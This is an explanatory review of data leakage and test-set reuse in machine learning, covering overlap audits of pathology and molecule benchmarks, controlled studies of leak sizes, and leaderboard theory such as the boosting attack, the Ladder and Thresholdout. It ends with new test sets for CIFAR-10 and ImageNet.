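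### Several records of one patient or molecule family

Two different records can still be too closely related to put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. Its training and test sets contained images of the same patients, although its claim was about new patients.

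Patient overlap between training and test data is widespread in benchmarks where models answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. Most of these benchmarks draw on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose slide identifiers include codes for the patient and the hospital. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used these codes to count overlaps in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*. The training set of one benchmark, WSI-Bench, included 83.1% of the patients in that benchmark's test set. It also included every patient in the test set of another, WSI-VQA, and 92.3% of the patients in a third, SlideBench.

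Separating patients does not remove every link between training and test data. WSI-VQA's training and test sets share no patients, but every test patient came from a hospital that also supplied training slides. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a model can detect the differences. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features that two common image encoders extract from slides, and it could reliably identify the hospital. It also picked the right patient 14% of the time with one encoder and 20% with the other, which is 45 and 65 times the rate expected from guessing.

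The effect on scores is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues ran one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on SlideBench and compared its accuracy on patients who were and were not in its training data. It scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on the patients it had seen in all four reported subsets. However, the subsets overlap, and each has only 14 to 58 items from unseen patients. In the largest comparison, the model got 65.9% of 325 items from seen patients right and 62.1% of 58 items from unseen patients, so the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −10 to +17 points. Published scores do not closely follow the amount of overlap either. SlideChat scored 81.2% on SlideBench with no detected patient overlap, while WSI-LLaVA scored 82.5% with 92.3% overlap and PathGen-LLaVA only 46.5% with 94.3%. These benchmarks cannot show how well a model would do on new patients at new hospitals, but nobody has measured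 how much worse it would be.

Molecules also come in families, because chemists often test many variants of one compound. LIT-PCBA is a benchmark for virtual screening, in which a program ranks a library of molecules by how likely each is to act on a particular protein. In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) tested a baseline that involves no learning and scores each test molecule by its similarity to the closest active molecule in the training set. They measured performance by the 1% enrichment factor, which is the number of active molecules in the top 1% of the ranking divided by the number expected in a random 1%. The baseline's median across the benchmark's 15 proteins was 4.15, the same as for two leading systems that compare molecules in three dimensions.

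The tie depends partly on using the median. The baseline's mean was 4.35, lower than the leading systems' 4.66 and 5.21. The highest possible enrichment also differs between proteins. After adjusting for that, one leading system had the best median and the other had the best mean. Four of the proteins have six or fewer active molecules in the test portion, so one molecule can change a protein's score considerably.

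Huang and colleagues also found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and test portions when they ignored differences in how the atoms are arranged in space. They found more than 350 closely similar pairs of active molecules across the split, 323 of them for a single protein, ALDH1. These overlaps cannot fully explain the baseline's result. The baseline compares test molecules only with active training molecules, so the shared inactive ones don't improve its score, and one protein has little influence on a median across 15 proteins. The audit concludes that the benchmark is beyond repair. A safer conclusion is that a leading median score on LIT-PCBA is weak evidence that a system can find new kinds of drug, because a system can reach such a score by looking up known active molecules.

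Overlap is especially misleading when it affects one class more than the other. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) compared ChEMBL, a database of tested compounds that researchers use for training, with DUD-E, an older screening benchmark. For ten proteins, ChEMBL included an average of 50% of DUD-E's active molecules but only 0.08% of its decoys, the molecules presumed inactive. The overlap in active molecules ranged from 1.2% for one protein to 99.1% for another. A model trained on ChEMBL could do well on some of these proteins by labelling every molecule it had seen in training as active.

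### Data from the future

If a model has to predict future events, a random split lets it train on information it would not have once deployed. A fraud detector might learn about a new scam from December's transactions and then get credit for spotting it in November's.

Larson and Leach compared a split by date with random splits on MOTIF, a collection of malicious programs with known dates. They trained a classifier on programs that had appeared by January 2020 and tested it on programs from the following 16 months. It identified the program's family correctly 20.6% of the time, compared with 45.4% on random splits of the same size. Some of this gap is due to duplicates, since 2.3% of the later test set had a near duplicate in training, against about 18% in the random splits. But even if the model got all the extra duplicates right only by memorizing them, they would account for at most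 16 of the 25 percentage points. The rest probably reflects changes in the malware over time.

### Features that encode the answer

Sometimes a feature in the data leaks the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure from records that included whether the patient took drugs for it. This made the prediction easy but useless for new patients who had not yet been diagnosed. Recognising such a feature takes knowledge of the subject, because the data alone don't show which facts would be available at the time of prediction.

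Automatic checks can still catch obvious leaks. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public datasets on loan defaults, flags any single column that separates defaulters from other borrowers almost perfectly. It also checks whether the order of the rows is related to who defaulted, as it would be if all the defaulters were listed first. The developers test each check by recreating the leak it should detect. After the full audit, they admitted 19 datasets and rejected seven.

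Removing the telltale columns may not be enough, because different leaks often occur together. In a case study from *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for auditing biomedical models, such columns accounted for 47% of the difference between a leaky analysis and a careful one. Feature selection and the design of the split accounted for the rest.

### Preprocessing before the split

Before training, researchers usually rescale each feature, fill in missing values and discard unhelpful columns. If they do this before splitting the dataset, the test examples influence the training data.

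How much information leaks depends on which preprocessing step is done before the split. Rescaling uses only the average and spread of each column, so one test example has very little influence. Balancing the classes can leak much more. If 5% of patients have a disease, a researcher may copy their records until the classes are equal, and a later random split will put copies of the same patient's record on both sides. Choosing features by how well they predict the labels is also risky, since it favours columns that match the test labels by chance.

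Errors in preprocessing helped produce a mistaken finding about civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine-learning models predicted the outbreak of civil war much better than logistic regression. One paper filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset filled in this way, and a fourth used features that were stand-ins for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

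### How common is leakage in published research?

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on its own training examples |
| Preprocessing on all the data | Copying rare cases before making the split |
| Feature selection on all the data | Choosing genes by how well they predict disease in all patients, including the test patients |
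| Duplicates | The same photograph in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period |
| Dependence between training and test examples | Images of one patient in both sets |
| Biased choice of test examples | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism |

The last type is broader than the usual meaning of leakage, because no information about the test examples has to reach the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces a score that overstates how well the model would do on the population of interest.

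Their 2023 survey found 22 reviews that reported leakage in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. They keep a running list on the Princeton University website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews.

These figures do not measure how common leakage is across all papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call their original count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code. But they searched for reviews that had found errors, and a single review in law supplied 156 of the 648 papers. Rates also vary widely between reviews, as the one in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

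The survey also leaves out modelling contests, whose hidden test sets prevent some errors. But researchers can still misuse a shared benchmark. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for identifying molecules from the masses of their fragments, as measured by mass spectrometry. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* examined 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year and found evaluation problems in at least 17, including leakage, models that relied on shortcuts, and programming errors.

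### How much does each leak add?

Most audits study one dataset or one kind of leak, which makes it hard to know which leaks matter most. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared many kinds of leak on 2,047 datasets. Each dataset is a table whose rows each belong to one of two classes, and the median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 features.

Roth used a paired design, running a correct procedure and a leaky one on each dataset with the same five folds and the same seed. The leak was the only intended difference. Roth measured the change in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

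Roth groups the leaks into four classes:

- Estimation leakage comes from fitting a preprocessing step, such as a scaler, on all the data.
- Selection leakage comes from using test results or labels to choose a model, a seed or a stopping point.
- Memorisation leakage comes from training on copies of test examples.
- Boundary leakage comes from a split that does not match the intended use, such as a random split for a forecasting problem.

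Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran a smaller study with a similar paired design. It made 600 comparisons across eight datasets, three kinds of model and five leaks, with five random splits of each dataset. The table shows the average change in AUC in both studies.

| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling with all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling missing values with all the data | not tested separately | −0.001 |
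| Selecting features with all the data | +0.001; +0.018 when features are numerous relative to rows | +0.019 |
| Target encoding with all the data | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Training on copies of test rows | about +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |
| Picking the best of 10 models by test score | +0.040 | not tested |
| Picking the best of 10 seeds by test score | +0.045 | not tested |
| Stopping training by test score | +0.008 | not tested |
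| Random split of time-ordered data | +0.023 | not tested |

Rescaling before the split made almost no difference in either study, though textbooks warn against it. None of Roth's estimation leaks raised AUC by more than 0.005 on average, and chaining three of them lowered it by 0.007.

Target encoding is different because it uses the labels. It replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in that category. If a postcode has only two rows and one is a test row, that row's label makes up half of the average. Sharma added categories unrelated to the outcome and varied the number of rows in each. The leak raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.059 with about two rows per category, but by only 0.006 with 50.

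The effect of duplicates depended on the model. In Sharma's study, copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set raised the AUC of random forests, which combine many decision trees, by 0.026, but raised that of logistic regression by only 0.007. Roth found the same pattern with six kinds of model. Single decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly, gained the most, and the simplest models gained the least.

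The largest effects in the table, from picking models and seeds, need more caution. Roth's correct procedure chose one model configuration at random, while the leaky procedure chose the one with the best test score. The chosen model was often better than a random one, so some of the 0.040 gain is real improvement. Roth used the gain from picking seeds to measure chance, and estimates that chance accounts for about 90% of the gain from picking models at typical dataset sizes. But a second experiment put the gain from the best of ten seeds at only 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same result with any seed. If 0.016 is the right measure, chance accounts for only about 40% of the gain from picking models.

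The two procedures may also not have been fully comparable. When the leaky procedure had only one configuration, it had nothing to select, so the average difference should have been close to zero, but it was −0.021. Chance should largely average out over 2,047 datasets, so this gap suggests that the procedures measured AUC in slightly different ways.

Larger datasets reduced the gain due to chance. With 10,000 rows, picking the best seed added just 0.005. Picking the best model still added 0.039, but Roth estimated that 90% of that came from choosing a model that was actually better.

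The result for time-ordered data comes from only 14 datasets, and the effect was positive in 57% of them. Roth compared training on the past with training on equally large random samples, so the difference does not come from having less data. As a check, Roth tested 92 datasets of currency prices, where past patterns should help little, and found an average effect of −0.006.

Both studies cover only two-class problems on tabular data and fairly simple models, with no neural networks. They also inserted the leaks deliberately, so the size of each effect depends on how much leakage they added, such as the number of copied rows. To test feature selection, Sharma added up to 300 columns of random noise, giving the procedure many chances to find a false pattern. The two studies are good evidence that leaks involving labels or copied examples matter more than leaks from rescaling. They cannot show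 which leak is worst for images or text, and the malware audit found larger losses from duplicates than either study suggests.

### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to split the data first and fit every preprocessing step on the training part alone. Common software such as scikit-learn can do this automatically, and it wastes no data. The other defences change which examples go into the test set, and all of them have drawbacks.

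A group split keeps all the records of one patient, hospital or customer on the same side. This requires identifiers, which many public datasets lack. Roth could test this kind of leak on only one dataset because most publishers remove the identifier columns. A group split also leaves fewer independent test cases, since a thousand slides from 50 patients still represent only 50 people. The right group depends on the claim. Separating patients is enough for a model that will serve new patients at the same hospitals, but a claim about new hospitals requires separating hospitals as well. Zhang and colleagues argue that the slide benchmarks cannot separate hospitals with data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, because the training sets already cover most of its hospitals.

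A time split trains on earlier data and tests on later data. This is close to how people use a forecasting model, but few datasets allow it. Roth searched 1,853 datasets for date or time columns and, apart from the currency data, found only 14 with real timestamps. The test set may also be small and tied to one period, and if that period was unusual, the score will be unusual too. In the malware experiment, the later period provided 299 programs from 53 of the full collection's 454 families.

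A similarity split keeps closely related examples together even when no identifier links them, as the scaffold split does for molecules with the same core structure. Its weakness is that it depends on how similarity is defined. LIT-PCBA used a splitting method designed to reduce this kind of bias, but the audit still found hundreds of similar pairs by a different measure. A very strict split can also be harder than the real task, because chemists often want predictions about new variants of a compound they already know.

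Deduplication can discard much of a dataset. Keeping one image from each group of near duplicates removed 58% of MaleVis. It also changed the mix of classes, and in one split the largest class grew from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test set. Some malware families had so few distinct images that none were left for testing. The measured loss of accuracy on MaleVis also depended on the cutoff, growing from 3.7 to 7.3 points as Larson and Leach loosened their definition of a near duplicate. If a virus scanner will often scan copies of programs in its training data, a test without copies will understate how well it performs in practice.

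Finding duplicates is error-prone. *CropCop* (2026), a project on recognising plant diseases, found 3,233 duplicate pairs across the split it had inherited and discarded that split. One of its detection methods was faulty, so its developers rechecked 2,031 suspected pairs and rejected 99. Barz and Denzler's cleaned version of CIFAR still contained some duplicates, and *Watertight Data Splits* (2025), a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, announced an updated version with more of them replaced.

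Changing the test set also makes new results incomparable with earlier ones, so every earlier model has to be tested again. Barz and Denzler could not find trained copies of any of the six networks they wanted to compare, so they had to retrain them all.

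## How far can repeated use of one test set mislead in theory?

Scores reveal information about a test set's labels, so using the set many times is unsafe even after removing duplicates and related records. How misleading the scores can become depends less on how many models people test than on whether they choose those models in response to earlier scores.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a team settles on k models before seeing any test result, then scores them all on the same n test examples. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading score. The probability that the test error differs from the expected error by more than ε is at most

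2 exp(−2ε²n).

The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This rule, the union bound, gives at most 2k exp(−2ε²n) for k models. Setting that equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within

ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

of their true values.

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6, so the limit is √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. It is 1.4 points for one model and 3.0 points for a million. The limit grows slowly because the number of models appears only inside a logarithm. It also applies to the highest-scoring model, since it holds for all the scores at once.

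### What fails when models depend on earlier scores

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the test examples. If a team designs its second model in response to the first one's score, the second model depends on the test examples, because a different test set might have led to a different model. The limit of 2 exp(−2ε²n) therefore no longer applies to it. The union bound is still valid, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer provides a limit for every model in the sum.

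One repair is to count every model that the team might have submitted. If the team follows a fixed plan for responding to scores, its first model is known in advance. A test set of n examples allows n + 1 different scores, so there are at most n + 1 possible second models, (n + 1)² possible third models, and so on. This collection is fixed before anyone draws the test set, so the union bound applies to it. But for k models, the logarithm of the collection's size is about k ln n, and the error limit becomes roughly √(k ln n/(2n)). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the limit is 68 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

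### The boosting attack

A limit this loose might just reflect a crude calculation. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that the danger is real by describing an attack that raises a leaderboard score without a model and without looking at the test examples. For a test with two possible labels, it has three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses and record their scores.
2. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below half, so that the list now scores above half.
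3. For each example, take the majority vote of the k lists, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's original version throws away the lists that scored below half. The version that reverses them instead, and so uses every list, comes from the code in a follow-up paper by Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*.

We can see why the attack works by counting a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average for a random list of n answers is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Step 2 replaces each average with its absolute value, which has a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Each list now averages about 0.8/√n per example. With 4,000 labels that is 0.013, so a typical list is right 50.6% of the time.

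The vote on one example adds up k of these +1s and −1s. The total has a mean of 0.8k/√n and a standard deviation of about √k, and the majority is right when the total is positive. The expected score on the reused labels is therefore about

Φ((0.8k/√n)/√k) = Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With 4,000 labels and 700 random lists, the final list's test score is Φ(0.33), or 63%. On fresh labels the list scores 50%, because its answers there are random guesses. The test score is therefore 13 points too high, even though only the last submission depended on earlier scores. For 700 lists fixed in advance, the union bound limits the error to 3.6 points. The original version of the attack, which discards about half the lists, reaches about 59%.

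Rounding scores and limiting submissions weaken the attack but don't stop it. A random list of answers typically scores about 0.8 points above or below 50% on 4,000 labels, so rounding the displayed scores to a tenth of a point hides very little. According to Blum and Hardt, the inflation still grows in proportion to √(k/n), for k submissions and n labels, when the displayed scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here. With a limit of five submissions a day, the attack reaches about 57% on 10,000 public labels in three months, while changing one answer at a time would reach only about 52%.

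Some metrics reveal labels much faster than accuracy does. Log loss scores the probability that an entrant gives to the correct label, and leaderboards display it to several decimal places. If an entrant gives a different probability to each example in a small batch, every combination of true labels produces a different score, so one score can reveal all the labels in the batch. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this method in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cancer screening and reached a perfect loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants without training a classifier.

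Developers can do something like the boosting attack without meaning to. If a team tries many small changes and combines the ones that raised the public score, it accumulates chance agreements with the test labels along with any real improvements.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's defence is the Ladder. The organiser chooses a margin η, and the server handles each submission in the same way:

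1. Compute the submission's error on the hidden labels, without displaying it.
2. If this error is lower than the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the best displayed accuracy is 80%. A submission that scores 80.7% doesn't change the display, and its developers learn only that it wasn't a clear improvement. One that scores 81.4% raises the displayed accuracy to 81%. To raise it again, the next submission must score more than 82%.

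An ordinary leaderboard is meant to score every submission accurately, but the Ladder is meant to do so only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed score and the true error of the best model submitted by then.

This weaker promise makes the counting argument work. The displayed error can fall by η at most about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. A complete history of the leaderboard needs to record only when those few changes occurred and what the new values were. The logarithm of the number of possible histories is therefore about (1/η) ln(k/η), where an ordinary leaderboard has k ln n. Applying the union bound to all the models in these histories gives an error of about √(ln(k/η)/(ηn)), plus up to η for improvements that the Ladder did not display. A small margin increases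 the first term and a large margin increases the second. The best compromise is a margin of order n^(−1/3), apart from logarithms, and the leaderboard error is then at most of order

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt's guarantee is much stronger than the one for an ordinary leaderboard, but it is still weak for realistic numbers of examples and submissions. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the bound from the terms in their proof is tightest at a margin of about 5 points, where it limits the error to about 16 points. The corresponding limits are 68 points for a leaderboard that shows every score and 2.3 points for models fixed in advance.

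The Ladder did far better than this against the boosting attack. Each time a random list sets a record, the next record becomes harder to reach, so k random lists produce only about ln k records, and the attacker learns nothing useful from the other lists. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public. The usual Kaggle scoring greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy. The Ladder's error was no larger than the best of k random lists would produce by luck, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to combine only the record-setting lists.

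The version of the Ladder in that simulation sets its margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each example and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Among the top ten, two submissions swapped places in the private ranking and three changed order in the public one, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. It doesn't show that such a competition needs the Ladder, because this contest had shown little overfitting without it.

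Multiple accounts weaken the guarantee if each account has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. If a team had 30 accounts, as Baidu did on ImageNet, the test set would need to be 30 times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which removes the need to know who owns which account.

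Hardt's 2017 paper reduced the error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples at the first rate, about 5.7 times as many at the second, and four times as many for models fixed in advance. The improved algorithm, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to the comparison with the previous best score and to each new score it displays.

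The noise defeats a cleverer attack by someone who is almost certain of the labels of some easy examples. The attacker answers many of these wrongly at first and corrects a few more in each submission, while guessing randomly on the rest of the test set. Successive submissions then keep setting records, so the original Ladder keeps displaying scores. Hardt proved that any leaderboard whose new scores stay close to the raw test scores has an error of at least order n^(−1/3) in the worst case. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. For a test set of 10,000 examples, that standard deviation is 3 points, which is large on a leaderboard where the top models are a few tenths of a point apart.

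Improving on the Shaky Ladder would be hard. Hardt proved that a leaderboard with a smaller error would also give a better method for answering arbitrary questions about a dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers, and researchers have made little progress on that general problem. No leaderboard can achieve an error below order √(ln k/n), because that much error is unavoidable even for models fixed in advance.

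### The reusable holdout

Answering adaptive questions in general is harder than running a leaderboard because every answer must be accurate, including those about models that turn out to be poor. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the study of this problem and inspired the Ladder. If an analyst collects fresh data for every question, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions. Adding noise to the answers reduces this growth to roughly the square root of the number of questions. Slower algorithms reduce it to a power of the logarithm of that number, but they take too long to run in practice. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer many more than n² adaptive questions from n examples.

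The noise comes from differential privacy, a method developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any single record barely changes the probability of any output. This also limits overfitting, because a model can fit the quirks of a test set only if the answers reveal something about particular examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, show that if an analyst sees the test set only through an algorithm with privacy parameter ε, the chance that the chosen model's test score is off by more than ε is at most

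6 exp(−ε²n).

This bound is nearly as strong as Hoeffding's 2 exp(−2ε²n) and, unlike Hoeffding's, applies to a model chosen in response to earlier answers. However, it requires making the answers less precise.

Their practical method is the reusable holdout ("holdout" is another word for the test set). The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the test set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each model's average scores on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, such as one percentage point, Thresholdout returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with noise added. It stops answering after returning a fixed number of these noisy test scores.

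Thresholdout can handle a number of queries exponential in n, provided that at most about n² models overfit. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) also describes SparseValidate, which answers questions such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a target. If nearly all the answers are as expected, the whole exchange has a short description. Few histories are then possible, so the counting argument used for the Ladder again shows that overfitting is limited. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposed a similar mechanism for a wider range of scientific hypotheses.

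In an experiment in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 noise features and a random label. A simulated analyst selected the features most correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the test set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 selected features, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the test set, and still found a good classifier when 20 of the features were informative. Thresholdout's settings were less cautious than the proof requires, so the experiment supports using the method in practice but does not test its formal guarantee.

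According to Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, organisers could run a leaderboard with Thresholdout, but the Ladder gives better accuracy. Thresholdout also suits modern neural networks poorly. Many of them score close to 100% on their training examples, so almost every submission would exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget. The number of test examples needed would then grow roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, and Thresholdout would lose its main advantage over simply adding noise.

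### Several ways to be the best

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reusing test sets often does less harm than the theory allows, as Roelofs and colleagues found on Kaggle. If researchers respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, they use the leaderboard as though it were running the Ladder. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show that this protection can fail when a benchmark scores models on several criteria.

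Suppose three models are submitted in turn. The first gets 10% of mathematics questions and 90% of coding questions wrong, the second gets 40% of each wrong, and the third gets 90% of mathematics questions and 10% of coding questions wrong. On a leaderboard that averages the two error rates, the second model lowers the best error rate from 50% to 40%, and the third, at 50%, doesn't set a record. But a user who cares only about coding would rank the third model first. If users can choose their own weights, each model sets a record under some weighting, and the leaderboard reveals information about all three.

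Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard that reports the best score so far under whatever weighting of the criteria a user requests. They define its frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of models in which each can beat all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting. With one criterion and a margin of γ, the capacity is about 1/γ, which is why the Ladder works. When users can combine the criteria freely, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A number of criteria proportional to log k is then enough for all k submissions to set records.

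Their main theorem gives the test-set size needed for a fixed level of accuracy:

- order log k, if the number of criteria stays fixed as submissions increase;
- order √k, if the number of criteria is at least a certain constant times log k.

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 submissions multiplies log k by 1.7 and √k by 10. The √k rate is the same as for answering arbitrary adaptive questions, so tracking only the best model no longer gives an advantage. Reaching even that rate takes a carefully designed algorithm that adds noise. A leaderboard that displays raw scores needs a test set of order k to withstand the boosting attack. The theorem does not give the value of the constant, so we cannot use it to calculate how many criteria would make a particular benchmark unsafe.

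The √k dependence remains even if the leaderboard only names an approximately best model and gives no scores. Restricting the weights is more effective than withholding scores. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the dependence reaches √k only when the number of criteria is of order k, rather than log k.

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a new model's scores only if they improve the best result by a margin under at least one allowed weighting. It considers every allowed weighting, not only the one a user has just requested, because a model that looks poor under those weights may be the best under the next user's. The Frontier Ladder achieves the log k rate when the number of criteria is fixed, but no algorithm can avoid the √k rate when there are many.

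### Attacks on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi used saved results from four language-model benchmarks to test how much extra feedback helps an attacker. For each benchmark they chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of random routers, each of which picks one of the two models to answer each question. The attacker submitted the routers, used the feedback to choose which to keep, and combined those by majority vote into a final router. This is the boosting attack with two real models in place of the labels 0 and 1.

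Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard displayed a router's overall result only if that result set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the leaderboard displayed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. They ran each attack 250 times, each time dividing the questions differently into a reused set and a held-out set. They counted a false winner whenever the final router ranked first against the genuine models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

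| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused questions | Submissions | Random routers with displayed results, Pareto / single score | False winners, Pareto / single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 529 / 2.3 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 12,964 / 0.008 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 100% / 61.2% |

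On average, the attack produced a false winner in 95.2% of trials with Pareto feedback and 48.5% with a single score. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions. Much of the gap between these rates comes from the number of results displayed. On HELM Lite, the random routers almost never beat the best genuine model overall, so the single-score attacker learned almost nothing, while Pareto feedback revealed the task scores of nearly 13,000 routers.

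The single-score rate is high for a defence that displayed only about two results per attack on three of the benchmarks. Much of that rate probably comes from picking the luckiest of thousands of routers on a small test set, which requires no adaptive choices. For 2,048 models fixed in advance and 204 questions, the union bound allows errors of up to roughly 17 points.

Requiring a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does, helped the single-score leaderboard more than the one with Pareto feedback. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut the single-score leaderboard's false-winner rate to 8.4%, but the rate with Pareto feedback was still 66.8%. Larger margins produced fewer false winners but hid real improvements and could make the displayed scores less accurate.

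These are deliberate attacks. They make far more submissions than most competitions allow and use routers designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether, and how often, ordinary model development causes the same damage. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons developers respond to and checking whether the resulting gains hold up on fresh data.

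## How much has test-set reuse misled people in practice?

In theory, a few hundred submissions can raise a test score by more than ten points without any real improvement in the model. But ordinary researchers don't deliberately exploit their benchmarks, and checks of old results against fresh data have usually found much less inflation.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each benchmark by repeating the original procedure. For CIFAR-10 they drew 2,000 images from the same web collection, and two members of the team labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet they built a set of 10,000 images by collecting photographs uploaded to Flickr in about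 the same period as the originals and paying crowd workers to pick out those that showed the right object.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop is equivalent to roughly five years of progress, and it is too large to be explained by chance, since sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point.

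The order of the models hardly changed. In percentages, the new accuracy was close to a linear function of the old one:

- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* concludes that the best way to do well on the new images was apparently to keep improving on the old ones.

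### Overfitting or harder images?

Some later writers have cited the drop as proof of overfitting. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that "All models are overfit to both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet". To test this reading, it helps to split the drop into parts, as Recht and colleagues did. Let S and S′ be the old and new test sets, D and D′ the populations behind them, and L a model's error. Then

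L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is distribution shift, and the third is the sampling error of the new test set. Comparing a series of models can separate overfitting from distribution shift, which is impossible with one model's scores. Newer models follow more choices made on the same test images, so overfitting should make them lose more accuracy on the new test set. But the most accurate models, which are mostly the newer ones, lost less.

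That argument needs care, because a model with 98% accuracy would probably lose fewer points than one with 85% even if the new images were equally hard for both. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that allows for this. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. Accuracy is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z rises with skill and falls with difficulty. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount c, accuracy changes from Φ(z) to Φ(z − c). The table gives c for some of the classifiers they tested.

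| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Added difficulty c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
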